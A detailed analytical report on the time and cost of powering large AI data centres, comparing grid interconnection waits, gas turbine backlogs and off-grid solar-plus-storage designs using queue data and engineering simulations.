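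The median was 22 months for plants that opened in 2008, 36 months for 2015 and 55 months for 2024. The next edition, published in July 2026, puts it at more than five years for 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the data for the laboratory, gives 5.5 years for 2025 and 4.8 years for the first half of 2026.

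The median counts only plants that have opened, so projects that are still waiting do not lengthen it, however long they have waited. It also lags behind current conditions. The plants that opened in 2024 mostly applied around 2020, and their waits reflect the rules and backlogs of those years. The 2026 improvement has the same lag, since a plant that opened this spring after 4.8 years applied in 2021, before the recent reforms.

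The data also cover regions unevenly. The laboratory had 2024 opening dates for 264 plants, 144 of them in Texas, where connection is fastest. It had none from New York or from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. A change in Texas's share of the sample can therefore move the national median even if no region gets faster or slower.

Rand and colleagues also divide the wait into the time before and after the interconnection agreement, the contract that sets a plant's connection terms and its share of the cost of grid upgrades. For plants that opened in 2024, the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 19 in 2015. The time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025. These add up to about six years, which is longer than the median for the whole process because the two figures describe different groups of projects.

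The time between signing a grid connection agreement and opening is mostly outside the grid operator's control. The typical solar plant that has opened in California since 2018 took more than four years. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to finding a buyer for the power, getting permits, and waiting for transmission lines.

Larger plants wait longer. Among plants that opened between 2010 and 2024, the median wait was 18 months for those under 5 MW and 56 months for those of 200 MW or more. Plants that could supply an AI site are in the second group.

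### Regions, and the share of projects ever built

Projects in Texas take about 23 months on average to go from connection request to agreement, compared with about 35 elsewhere. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, uses an approach called "connect and manage", in which it connects plants without first requiring upgrades to the wider network and tells some of them to cut their output when lines are full. Developers there can start earlier but face more of these cuts. In most other regions, developers have to wait until the operator has worked out which upgrades are needed and who pays for them.

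Most requests never lead to a plant. The table shows what had happened by the end of 2024 to requests that developers filed from 2000 to 2019, according to Rand and colleagues.

| Plant type | Share of requests built | Share of capacity built |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 30% | 17% |
| Wind | 20% | 15% |
| Solar | 13% | 9% |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 9% |
| Batteries alone | 8% | 5% |
| All types | 19% | 13% |

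Part of the gap between gas and solar-plus-storage is due to the age of the requests, since 28% of those for solar with batteries were still active. The share of capacity built ranged from 8% in New York to 22% in Texas. Signing an agreement makes a project more likely to be built but does not guarantee it. Of the agreements that developers signed from 2000 to 2021, 49% had led to a working plant by the end of 2024, and 36% had ended in withdrawal.

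The completion rate is low partly because applications are cheap, so a developer can file for several sites and keep the best one. A 13% completion rate therefore doesn't mean that a serious project with land and a buyer has a 13% chance of completion.

### NextEra's 12 to 18 months

John Ketchum, who heads the American power company NextEra, says renewables and batteries can reach the grid in 12 to 18 months, according to Tech Times. NextEra builds and sells such plants, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. His estimate is also much shorter than the 35 months that plants opening in 2024 took after their agreements were signed, and less than a third of the full wait.

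The two are consistent if the 12 to 18 months start when a customer signs a contract for a project that already has land, permits and a connection agreement. NextEra has a backlog of about 33 GW, so it may well have such projects ready. Twelve to 18 months is plausible for construction, but it doesn't apply to a site that a data-centre developer chooses today.

### Reforms and the shrinking queue

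Grid operators used to study connection requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. If a project dropped out late, the operator often had to redo the studies for projects behind it. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, approved Order 2023 to change this. Operators now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready. Developers must show that they control 90% of the project's land when they apply, pay larger deposits, and face penalties for withdrawing. Operators that miss study deadlines also pay penalties.

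Queues have shrunk since then. The capacity waiting for a connection fell from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, and developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. In California the queue fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, and the batteries in it fell from 146 to 43 GW, according to S&P Global (2026). The queues in Texas and in SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, held steady or grew over the same three years.

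Some of the withdrawals were only administrative. PJM, which runs the grid from Virginia to Chicago and stopped reviewing new requests in 2022, required every project left in its old queue to reapply by April 2026. It then removed 353 projects, totalling 43 GW, that had not reapplied. Other developers left because of the 2025 tax changes, or because large study groups in MISO and SPP reached the point where members had to pay more or leave, as Interconnection.fyi explained in *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026).

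Weak projects now leave the queue earlier, which is a better sign that the reforms work. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025 and 40 in 2024. The removal of very old requests raised the earlier medians, so the drop somewhat overstates the improvement. Agreements are also coming faster, and the grid operators in California, Texas, the Midwest and the central plains each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025.

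The reforms help gas plants as well as solar. Gas capacity in the queues rose from 247 to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, while solar fell by 4.7% to 682 GW. MISO, SPP and PJM have also opened temporary fast tracks for plants they consider essential to reliability.

### Why these queues are a poor guide for a data centre

No national record shows how long large electricity users wait for a connection. Newkirk and colleagues therefore assign each state the median wait of power plants in its region from 2018 to 2023, which gives 2.5 to 5 years. They call this the best available benchmark but warn that the process for generators may differ systematically from the process for users.

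In some ways the substitution makes the wait look too long. A solar developer may sign an agreement and then spend two years looking for a buyer and a loan, and those years count toward the median. An AI company that has already ordered its chips would not have this delay. Order 2023 applies to generators, and a data centre normally deals with its local utility under a separate procedure.

In other ways, the record understates the wait for a data centre. An operator studying a new solar plant checks whether the lines can carry its power away, and can switch the plant off when they are full. A utility studying a 1 GW data centre must check whether lines and power plants can serve it on the evening of the year when supply is tightest. If they can't, someone has to build more lines and power plants, which may take longer than the study. Few plants in the record are as large as the biggest AI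 sites, and a new line for a site that size could take a decade.

The median wait in generator queues may overstate how long a data centre takes to connect where the grid has spare capacity, and could understate it by years where the grid has none.

### Gas turbines and transformers

A gas plant can run at any hour, but the turbines are hard to get. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 116 GW in July 2026, according to Jaffe (2026) in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. In the second quarter it shipped 3 GW and signed up another 20 GW. Its deliveries now stretch into 2031, up from 2029 in December 2025 (Energy Central, 2025).

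The company would need almost four years to deliver 116 GW at the 30 GW a year it plans to produce in 2030, and almost six at 20 GW a year. Germany's Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW and quotes a wait of about three years. Japan's Mitsubishi has 32 to 35 GW on order and, according to Tech Times, quotes delivery between 2028 and 2030 for new orders.

These figures also come from sellers, and a long order book helps a manufacturer raise prices. Many of the gigawatts are reservations for production slots, which commit buyers less than orders do. GE Vernova expects to have 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, of which only about 90 GW would be firm orders (Reuters, *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*). The company's chief executive told investors in October that orders had slowed that autumn (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage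 manufacturer*), but in December he raised his forecast for the quarter from at least 13 GW to 15–20 GW. Buyers may therefore give up some slots, but the queue has not started to shorten.

The turbine is only part of the wait. Newkirk and colleagues assume that 70% of a gas plant's construction can go ahead before the turbine arrives and the other 30% has to follow it:

time to power = turbine wait + 0.3 × construction time

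With a turbine wait of 36 months and a construction time of 40 months, the formula gives 48 months. It holds only when the turbine arrives after the crews have finished the other 70% of the work, which takes 28 months here. If the turbine arrives earlier, the plant still takes the full 40 months, so a developer who already owns a turbine saves eight months in this example. The 36-month wait was the shortest that any manufacturer had quoted, and a 2031 delivery slot would add one to two years.

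Solar and wind plants also face a shortage of step-up transformers, which plants that feed a transmission line need to raise their voltage to that of the line. American buyers waited an average of 144 weeks (33 months) for one in the second quarter of 2025, and 128 weeks for the large transformers used in substations, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Power Magazine. The wait for transformers was about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By May 2026, buyers of the highest-capacity units faced waits of up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

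Developers who order early can overlap this wait with the connection study, which takes about as long. An off-grid site can avoid much of it, because its power never has to reach transmission voltage. Newkirk and colleagues modelled an off-grid design with AC distribution in which power crosses the campus at 34.5 kilovolts, a voltage within the range of distribution networks. Smaller distribution transformers took about 30 weeks in 2025, down from over 100 in 2023, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. Newkirk and colleagues' DC design needs no transformers of this kind, but it relies on some protective equipment that is not yet on the market.

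### How fast the data centres go up

The largest American AI data centres have taken about one to two years to go from cleared ground to 1 GW of power, according to Epoch AI's satellite record. Epoch counts from the first visible land clearing or local construction permit. It dates first operation from documents, or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment, and assumes by default that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete. It works out when a site reached 1 GW from permits, company statements and a model that estimates power from the cooling equipment.

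The dates are approximate. The cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two, although it was within a factor of 1.5 in the cases the researchers could check, and some permits describe planned capacity. The build times also leave out earlier steps such as buying land and negotiating for power, whereas the times in the queue studies start years before construction. Even so, a campus that takes two years to build will be finished well before a power plant that enters the queue on the day the campus breaks ground.

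### A site chosen in January 2027

Suppose a developer who needs full power for a large AI data centre chooses a site in January 2027 and begins every application and order that month. The table adds each option's duration to that date.

| Option | Months | First month of full power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 12–24 | January 2028 – January 2029 | satellite record |
| Off-grid solar-plus-storage | 24 | January 2029 | model assumption |
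| Off-grid solar-plus-storage, 50% slower | 36 | January 2030 | sensitivity test |
| Grid connection for the data centre | 30–60 | July 2029 – January 2032 | generator queues as a proxy |
| Solar plant with a signed agreement | 12–18 | January – July 2028 | seller's statement |
| The same | 35 | December 2029 | median of finished plants |
| Gas plant, turbine already secured | 40–42 | May – July 2030 | model assumption |
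| Gas plant, turbine ordered now | 48–71 | January 2031 – December 2032 | quoted deliveries plus 12 months |
| New solar or onshore wind plant on the grid | 55–66 | August 2031 – July 2032 | medians for 2024 and 2025 |
| New transmission line | 60–168 | January 2032 – January 2041 | rough estimate |
| Offshore wind farm | 72–132 | January 2033 – January 2038 | rough estimate |

Off-grid solar has the shortest estimated build time of the options that start from an empty site, but that estimate has the weakest evidence. Newkirk and colleagues took their figure of 24 months from an earlier study and industry experts, not from finished projects. They also assume that developers can get land without delay, and they apply the same 24 months to every site. A 1 GW site would need 5 to 6 GW of panels, several times as much as the largest American solar plant has. Masdar's project in Abu Dhabi is the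 first test at that size, and it has desert land and government backing. With a year's delay, off-grid solar would still be faster than a newly ordered gas plant, but it would no longer be faster than a quick grid connection.

A grid-connected solar farm with a signed agreement could produce its first power in 2028 or 2029, but the data centre would still need its own connection. The developer gets full power only when both are ready, and the data centre's connection usually takes longer.

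A site could start some of its computers months before the full-power date in the table, because crews can finish solar panels and batteries in blocks and connect each block to a finished hall. Small gas units can also arrive one by one, and many reach customers sooner than the large turbines on order.

Construction times can change which plants are worth building, even if nothing else changes. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) compares two runs of a grid-planning model. When every plant and line could be built instantly, the cheapest plan had 59.5 GW of gas, 21.7 GW of wind and 4.7 GW of solar. With realistic construction times, solar rose to 43.9 GW and wind to 24.5 GW, and the plan used more storage.

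### One plant and hundreds at once

A two-year construction time says little about how many plants a region can finish in a year. The two are linked by a simple identity:

capacity under construction = capacity finished per year × construction time

American builders finished 34.7 GW (DC) of large solar plants in 2025. If each took two years, they had about 70 GW under way at any time. If developers now start 50 GW of projects a year but crews can still finish only 35 GW, the backlog grows by 15 GW a year. After three years, a new project waits about 15 months for a crew before its two years of construction begin. The total time to power has then risen by more than half, even though each plant is no harder to build.

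A 1 GW off-grid AI site with 6 GW of solar panels would use about a sixth of the large-scale solar capacity that US developers built in 2025. The IEA forecasts that the US will add 47 GW a year of solar of all sizes, which would be enough for about eight such sites a year if none of it went elsewhere.

The interconnection queue probably does not limit the total capacity built each year. At the end of 2025, about a third of the solar capacity in the queues, or nearly 250 GW, already had a draft or signed interconnection agreement. That is nine years of large solar construction at the 2025 pace, and more than four years' worth even if half of these projects fail. By comparison, Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* records about 50 GW of plants of all kinds leaving the queues in 2025 by starting operation. Faster interconnection studies would help a developer with a particular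 site, but they would not by themselves raise the number of plants finished each year.

Equipment can limit that number too. Transformer factories worldwide added 86 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of yearly capacity in 2025, and one GVA can carry up to 1 GW. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts that the yearly increase will approach 160 GVA by 2028, with nearly 40% of the expansion in the United States. Each gigawatt of new supply passes through several transformers on its way to a user, so the extra output will support fewer gigawatts than these totals suggest. It should still shorten the waits before 2030 if demand does not grow faster.

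Manufacturing capacity limits gas more than solar. GE Vernova plans for 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030, and Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year. Even running continuously, 46 GW of gas plants would produce an average of about 46 GW, well below the 73 GW by which average solar output grew in 2025. Customers worldwide are competing for those turbines. Solar is harder to site, though, because it needs far more land than gas, and so the consent of many more landowners and neighbours.

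Rystad Energy, which tracks individual projects, expects that more than half of the power capacity data-centre developers have announced will not materialise by 2035. It blames grid queues, equipment delays and permitting, and says skilled labour is also short across the power sector.

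## Engineering simulations of off-grid solar and batteries

Off-grid solar panels and batteries may be the fastest way to power a large AI site on empty land, if a developer can finish them in 24 months. Almost everything engineers know about the cost and reliability of such a site comes from simulations, because companies have so far tried these systems mainly at small scale. The AI cloud company Crusoe, for example, has worked with a battery recycler and a solar firm on an off-grid system for smaller data centres, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

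### From sunlight to a design

The simulations all follow roughly the same steps, and the study by Newkirk and colleagues is the most detailed example. It begins with the load. A server with eight H100 chips draws 7.3 kW on average during training and 8.5 kW at most. The researchers add cooling for each hour of the year from the local temperature and humidity. They then size the power equipment for the highest demand it might face:

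design load = number of servers × 8.5 kW × PUE in the hottest hours × 1.05

A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers, which can draw 106 MW. A PUE of about 1.17 and the 5% safety margin bring the design load to 131 MW. The site uses about 100 MW on average.

For weather, most simulations use a typical meteorological year, which combines hourly records of ordinary months from several decades. A program then calculates the output of panels that track the sun from each hour's sunlight and temperature, less 14% for dirt, shade, wiring and similar losses.

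A dispatch rule then decides where the power goes in each hour. Solar output goes to the computers first. Any surplus charges the battery until it is full, and the rest goes to waste. When the panels fall short, the battery makes up the difference until it is empty:

solar above load: stored energy rises by (solar − load) × charging efficiency

solar below load: stored energy falls by (load − solar) ÷ discharging efficiency

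The program counts the hours in which the site received all the power it needed and checks whether they meet the target, which here is 99% of the year.

In the last step, Newkirk and colleagues try solar arrays of 1 to 15 times the load and batteries with a power rating of 1 to 10 times the load, discard every design that misses the target, and keep the cheapest. A design must meet the target when the equipment is old as well as when it is new. They assume that panels lose 1% of their output in the first year and 0.55% in each later year, and that batteries have lost about 11% of their capacity by year 13, when the owner replaces them. They repeat the search at 4,317 points across the continental United States.

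"Cheapest" means the lowest levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of the system divided by the electricity it delivers:

levelised cost = present value of all costs ÷ present value of all electricity delivered

Present value gives less weight to later years. At the study's 7% discount rate, a dollar or a kilowatt-hour ten years from now counts about half as much as one today.

### What a cloudy week costs

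These designs are so large more because of cloudy spells than because of nights. On a clear day, a 1 GW site with 6 GW of panels and a battery that lasts one night might generate 36 GWh, or 6 GWh per gigawatt of panels, while its computers need 24 GWh. If five cloudy days followed, with each gigawatt of panels producing only 2.5 GWh a day, the site would generate 15 GWh a day. It would be 9 GWh short each day, or 45 GWh in total.

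Newkirk and colleagues' cost inputs come to roughly $270 per kWh for batteries and $1,000 per kW for solar. At those prices, covering the shortfall with batteries would cost about $12 billion. Adding enough panels to generate 24 GWh even on a dark day, another 3.6 GW, would cost $3.6 billion. The developer could also let the computers stop for nine hours a day for five days, since those 45 hours are within the 88 hours a year that a 99% target allows.

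Panels are therefore the cheaper way to protect against long cloudy periods, and designers buy far more of them than a normal day requires. In the simulation for Albuquerque, New Mexico, the panels' peak output is about eight times the site's load. The battery fills within the first hours of sun, and most of the midday output goes to waste.

In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, an early estimate of what the last few hours of reliability cost, the energy writer Austin Vernon (2024) simulated two versions of a 100 MW data centre with 18 hours of batteries. In one, the solar panels had to power the site through the darkest day of the year. In the other, the diesel generators that data centres already keep for emergencies supplied about 1% of the year's electricity.

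| City | Panels, no generators (MW) | Panels, generators supply 1% (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson, Arizona | 1,477 | 583 |
| Yuma, Arizona | 1,773 | 526 |
| El Paso, Texas | 3,017 | 606 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 4,216 | 851 |

The generators reduced the size of the solar array by 60% to 80%. Vernon estimated that the Yuma system with generators would cost about $7,000 per kilowatt of data-centre power after the federal tax credit, more than a gas plant but less than the newest American nuclear reactors. The model was rough and used only one year of weather data.

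Newkirk and colleagues later found that the sunlight in the worst five days of the year predicted the cost of power much better than the annual total did. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but power would cost 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. Across the country, costs ranged from 15 cents in the steadiest sun to $1.10 on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington.

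A typical year is pieced together from ordinary months, so it leaves out the worst weeks. The researchers redesigned the system at 28 sites for each actual year from 2010 to 2023. The average cost was a median of 4.5% higher than the typical-year figure, but in a few bad years the cost was more than 20 cents per kWh higher. A site built for a typical year would miss its 99% target in one of those years.

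### Mixing solar with gas

The idea became widely known through *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a December 2024 white paper by Kyle Baranko and four co-authors at Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe. They assumed gas generators on the site and estimated how much of the energy solar and batteries could supply at a reasonable cost. A system that met 44% of demand with solar would cost nearly the same as an off-grid gas plant, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models*. One with 90% solar would cost much less than Microsoft had agreed to pay for power from the restarted Three Mile Island nuclear reactor.

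Panels without batteries could serve about 44% of the load on a clear day in Las Vegas, so the 44% design mostly saves fuel in daylight. Both designs still need generators that can run the whole site on a dark day. An example command in *clean_ai*, a copy of the paper's cost calculator posted by pythonergy, pairs a 100 MW load with 125 MW of gas generation.

The white paper also identified land in the American Southwest, 95% of it privately owned, that could host 1,200 GW of such systems near gas pipelines. In a passage quoted by the forum user Shadow, it estimated the time to operation at "around 2 years", with one to two years for land and permits and one to two years for construction. The stages would take two to four years unless they overlap, so "around 2 years" is the optimistic end. Baranko and McWalter later wrote in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* that financing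 is an obstacle because lenders are wary of a kind of project that nobody has built at scale.

### Four ways to power 100,000 chips

Newkirk and colleagues compare four ways to power the same computers: solar and batteries on an AC network, solar and batteries on a DC network, gas turbines with diesel backup, and grid power bought at the local industrial price. They don't consider combinations of these options.

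On energy cost alone, the grid is usually cheapest. In Houston it costs 5.5 cents per kWh. Gas is cheaper than solar at large sites in most places, because larger turbines are more efficient and cost less per unit of output, while solar and batteries cost about the same per kilowatt at any size. At a site in eastern Colorado, gas and DC solar cost the same at around 30 MW, and gas is cheaper above that. Solar has the advantage at smaller sites and in the sunny belt from southern California to Colorado and New Mexico. In southeastern California, where grid power costs 18.5 cents per kWh, DC solar is the cheapest option at every reliability level plotted.

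*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It compared nine on-site technologies with a grid whose price rises as data centres use more power, and found that "nothing beats the wire". An efficient gas plant could generate power at 4.7 cents per kWh, but the complete site would pay about 11.4 cents, including standby charges.

### AC and DC networks

An off-grid site that distributes power as AC has to convert it from DC to AC and back between the panels and the chips, while a DC site changes only the voltage. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, about 90% of the panels' output reaches the computers on the DC network, compared with 83% on the AC one. More power is lost when it passes through the battery, and losses on that path affect cost the most. Each percentage point of loss avoided between the battery and the computers lowers the system's cost by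 0.7–0.9%.

DC networks are on average 18%, or 9 cents per kWh, cheaper than AC networks. About half of the saving comes from lower energy losses and half from not buying inverters. At the 131 MW site in the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC power costs 27 cents per kWh and AC power 33 cents, a difference with a present value of $570 million over the life of the project.

Those savings depend on equipment that engineers have not yet combined at this scale. Vernon explains that DC switches have to be much larger than AC switches because an AC arc weakens each time the current reverses, dozens of times a second, while a DC arc has the full voltage behind it all the time. Newkirk and colleagues warn that early projects may achieve only part of the gain. The DC advantage they calculate would disappear if the solar plant's DC equipment and installation cost 1.6 to 2 times their estimate.

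### The price of another nine

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine costs more than the last because the designer has to prepare for rarer weather.

Each additional nine of uptime is worth less and costs more. If a chip rents for $2.40 an hour, as Newkirk and colleagues assume, and uses about 1 kWh in that time, going from 90% to 99% uptime lets it run for another 9% of the year, which is worth about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour the site uses. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about 2 cents. Newkirk and colleagues' own estimate for the first step is about 20 cents, and they found that DC solar could provide it for less than that in every US climate zone except Seattle's. The step to 99.9% was not worth its cost in any zone.

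A stoppage could cost more than the lost hours if it interrupts a training run, and less if the operator can slow some of the chips instead of stopping them. Vernon supports the second point by comparing prices. Backup generators cost about $800 per kilowatt, while a data centre with its servers costs about $40,000 per kilowatt, so buying 1% more computers to make up for slow days would cost about $400 per kilowatt.

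The simulations count hours lost to weather but not to breakdowns in the solar plant, and an hourly model cannot show whether the network stays stable from one second to the next. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, points out that large solar farms in California, Texas and Australia have had to cut their output because of rapid electrical disturbances. Reinhardt, whose company works on software for such sites, proposes running a 1 MW site for several months, then 10 MW and 100 MW sites, and deliberately causing faults at each size.

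### Putting a price on waiting

The central idea in Newkirk and colleagues' paper is to treat delay as a cost of electricity. While a site waits for power, its chips are not earning anything, so the researchers add the value of the lost computing to the levelised cost:

lost computing = idle hours × number of chips × rental price per chip-hour

speed-adjusted cost = present value of (building and running costs + lost computing) ÷ present value of electricity delivered

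For example, a chip that uses 1 kWh an hour could be powered in two ways over a 27-year period. Off-grid solar costs 27 cents per kWh and takes two years to build, while the grid costs 8 cents and takes four years. Without discounting, the solar option loses two years of computing at $2.40 an hour (2 × 8,760 × $2.40), or about $42,000. That adds 19 cents to each of the 219,000 kWh the chip uses in the remaining 25 years.

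| Cents per kWh | Off-grid solar, 2 years | Grid, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Levelised cost | 27 | 8 |
| Lost computing, no discounting | 19 | 42 |
| Speed-adjusted cost, no discounting | 46 | 50 |
| Lost computing, 7% discount rate | 43 | 95 |
| Speed-adjusted cost, 7% discount rate | 70 | 103 |

Solar is cheaper overall in both cases, although its electricity costs more than three times as much. Discounting increases solar's advantage because the lost computing falls in the first years, which are barely discounted, while most of the electricity comes decades later. At a 7% discount rate, solar is cheaper if an hour of the chip's time is worth more than 88 cents.

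### Where solar comes out cheapest

With the adjustment, DC solar is the cheapest of the four options in 85% of American locations and the grid is cheapest in the other 15%. Gas is almost never the cheapest, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. The grid is cheapest where the wait is short and prices are low, as in East Texas and Georgia, or where sunlight is weak and the wait is the shortest in the country, as in Maine. Upstate New York has similarly weak sunlight but a longer queue, so solar is cheapest there.

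These results assume that a gas plant takes four years. If it takes three, solar is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. Gas then leads in the upper Midwest, the Appalachians and the Pacific Northwest.

The median break-even value of a chip-hour, at which DC solar and the grid cost the same, is $1.61. The break-even value is under $1 in the sunniest regions and over $4 in the cloudiest. The baseline value of $2.40 per chip-hour is well above the median, which leaves some room for error.

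The percentages describe how much of the country's land favours solar, not how many of the likely sites do. The country is divided into tiles, and a tile in an empty part of Nevada counts as much as one in Northern Virginia. The figures are therefore more useful to a developer who can build anywhere than to one who needs to be near users.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The ranking depends mostly on time and the value of a chip-hour, and little on the cost of solar. In the earlier version of the study, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, DC solar was cheapest in 70–89% of locations, depending on how long gas took. The researchers then changed their weather data and redesigned the site's network for larger campuses. At the same site in southeastern Colorado, the cost of DC solar rose from 18.5 cents per kWh in the earlier version's supplement to 28.8 cents,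 and the cost of AC solar rose from 22.3 to 37.4 cents. Yet the share of locations where solar was cheapest fell only from 89% to 85% in the main case.

The newer version's figures for the Colorado site show how much each year matters.

| Option | Assumed build time | Levelised cost | Speed-adjusted cost | Speed-adjusted cost with another build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 28.8 cents | 73 cents | 100 cents at 3 years |
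| AC solar and batteries | 2 years | 37.4 cents | 82 cents | 109 cents at 3 years |
| Gas turbines | 4 years | 17.3 cents | 126 cents | 65 cents at 2 years |

Solar that takes three years still costs less than gas that takes four. If both took three years, gas would be slightly cheaper, at about 95 cents. If both took two, gas would be cheaper by 8 cents. AC solar also costs less than four-year gas, so solar's advantage over gas at this site does not depend on untested DC equipment.

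The assumption that the solar plant can be built in two years needs good evidence, but it has little beyond the white paper's optimistic estimate. A solar designer consulted for the study gave an average of 18 months and a range of 16 to 24 for typical combined solar and battery projects, which would not have included off-grid plants for data centres. It is also doubtful that the time generators wait to connect to the grid shows how long a data centre would wait. The study leaves out the cost of any new lines and substations, so the grid may be more expensive than it appears.

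For gas power, Newkirk and colleagues model only turbines and assume that all of them take three years to deliver, which may be too long. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a plan in which small gas turbines or gas engines, together with batteries, power the first buildings after about 24 months. The grid connection follows after four to five years, and solar panels are an optional addition at that stage. If that schedule is realistic, gas would be faster than solar at the Colorado site. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that late pipelines had affected a 1.3 GW gas project for Oracle and that labour shortages were growing.

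The value of a chip-hour is just as uncertain. The study uses one rental price for one type of chip and tests a range from $1 to $4. At $1, DC solar in Colorado would still cost less than four-year gas (47 cents versus 63). But the grid would beat solar in most of the country, since the median break-even is $1.61. Newkirk and colleagues regard $2.40 as a floor, because a company that trains leading models presumably gets more value from its chips than it would by renting them out.

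The $2.40 an hour may also be too high, because the rent has to cover the chip, the building and the electricity. A developer whose chips are already in a warehouse loses nearly all of the rent, but one who can postpone the purchase or install the chips at another site loses only the profit. If those costs took $1 of every $2.40, the loss would be $1.40 an hour, and the grid would be cheaper than solar in more than half of the locations. The researchers say they do not assume the chips are bought early and left idle, but they still count the whole rent. They note that an early power supply is worth less when the chips arrive late, which is a real possibility during the current memory shortage.

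The study's battery prices probably make solar look too expensive. It uses $826 per kilowatt for the cells in a four-hour battery, or about $206 per kWh, and $127 per kWh for replacements 13 years later. BloombergNEF put the average price of stationary battery packs in 2025 at $70 per kWh. The study's figure may cover more equipment, and American buyers pay more because of tariffs. But at $70, power from the Colorado site would cost about 22.5 cents per kWh instead of 28.8, even before redesigning the system to use more batteries.

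### Wind and hydrogen

Newkirk and colleagues leave wind for future work, noting that it is plentiful in the upper Midwest, where solar does badly. In the example of the five dark days, 1.1 GW of wind turbines running at the American average of 34% of capacity would have produced the missing 9 GWh a day. Cloudy weather is often windy but not always, so a simulation would have to test wind and solar together, hour by hour.

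Some simulations include wind. Irion, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers*, searched for combinations of solar, wind and batteries for a data centre in Berkeley and one in Houston. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), which sizes batteries for sites with solar, wind and gas, cites earlier work in which mixtures of renewables and storage lowered costs and improved reliability. Adding wind would probably lower the energy cost where solar is weakest, but wind farms take longer to permit, which matters a lot once the cost of delay is included.

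Storage that lasts for weeks would deal with cloudy spells and winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* describes a 1 GW site that turns surplus solar power into hydrogen, stores it in underground salt caverns and later converts it back to electricity. The hydrogen would save $1.1 billion a year, or about 13 cents for every kilowatt-hour the site uses, compared with batteries alone, which are an expensive way to cover every hour of the year. The design works only near suitable salt formations.

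### Panels, batteries and land for 1 GW

Newkirk and colleagues fully specify one design, for 50,000 chips in southern California. It has a design load of 65.3 MW, with 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. The average load is about 50 MW, only about 11% of the panels' full power. Scaling the design up in proportion is reasonable because the cost per kilowatt of solar and batteries hardly changes with size. The table compares the design with the Yuma estimate, using the study's figure of 4.17 acres (1.7 hectares) per megawatt for both.

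| Design for 1 GW | Panels | Batteries | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon, Yuma, no generators | 17.7 GW | 18 GWh | 300 km² |
| Vernon, Yuma, generators supply 1% | 5.3 GW | 18 GWh | 90 km² |
| Newkirk and colleagues, 1 GW design load | 6.8 GW | 16 GWh | 115 km² |
| Newkirk and colleagues, 1 GW average load | 8.9 GW | 21 GWh | 150 km² |

The white paper's design with 90% solar needs a similar area. Reinhardt reports that a 500 MW version would need 19.7 square miles (51 km²) of solar farm, slightly less than the area of Manhattan, and estimates that the farm would use about 5 million panels. The batteries would occupy 0.12 square miles and the gas generators 0.04.

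At the study's prices, the solar and batteries for 1 GW of design load would cost about $11 billion. Reinhardt estimates that a complete 500 MW off-grid site, including computers, would cost $25–30 billion, so power would be about a fifth of the total.

Panels are the easiest part to supply. Factories can make about 1,000 GW a year, and a 1 GW site would use 0.7% of that. The 300 GW of factory capacity that stood idle in 2025 could supply 44 such sites a year. Batteries would be much harder to supply, since 44 sites would need about 710 GWh, nearly three times what the world added to its grids in 2025. Battery factories also make cells for electric cars, so they could supply more than grid projects used that year, but AI companies would compete with carmakers and utilities for the output. In the United States, one 1 GW site would need 4 GW of batteries, more than a quarter of the 15 GW that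 developers added in 2025.

Most lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type used in these designs, depend on materials from China. A storage specialist told Newkirk and colleagues that a large order takes about 12 months with existing suppliers. Setting up new production, for instance after an export ban, would take 18 to 36 months, and that delay alone could eliminate solar's time advantage over gas.

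EPRI expects American AI capacity to grow by about 45 GW by 2030. Supplying all of it in this way would take about 310 GW of panels, 730 GWh of batteries and 5,200 km² of land. The IEA expects the United States to install 280 GW of solar for every purpose from 2026 to 2031, so American builders would have to more than double their solar construction. The land is available, since the white paper found room in the Southwest for more than 25 times the 45 GW needed.

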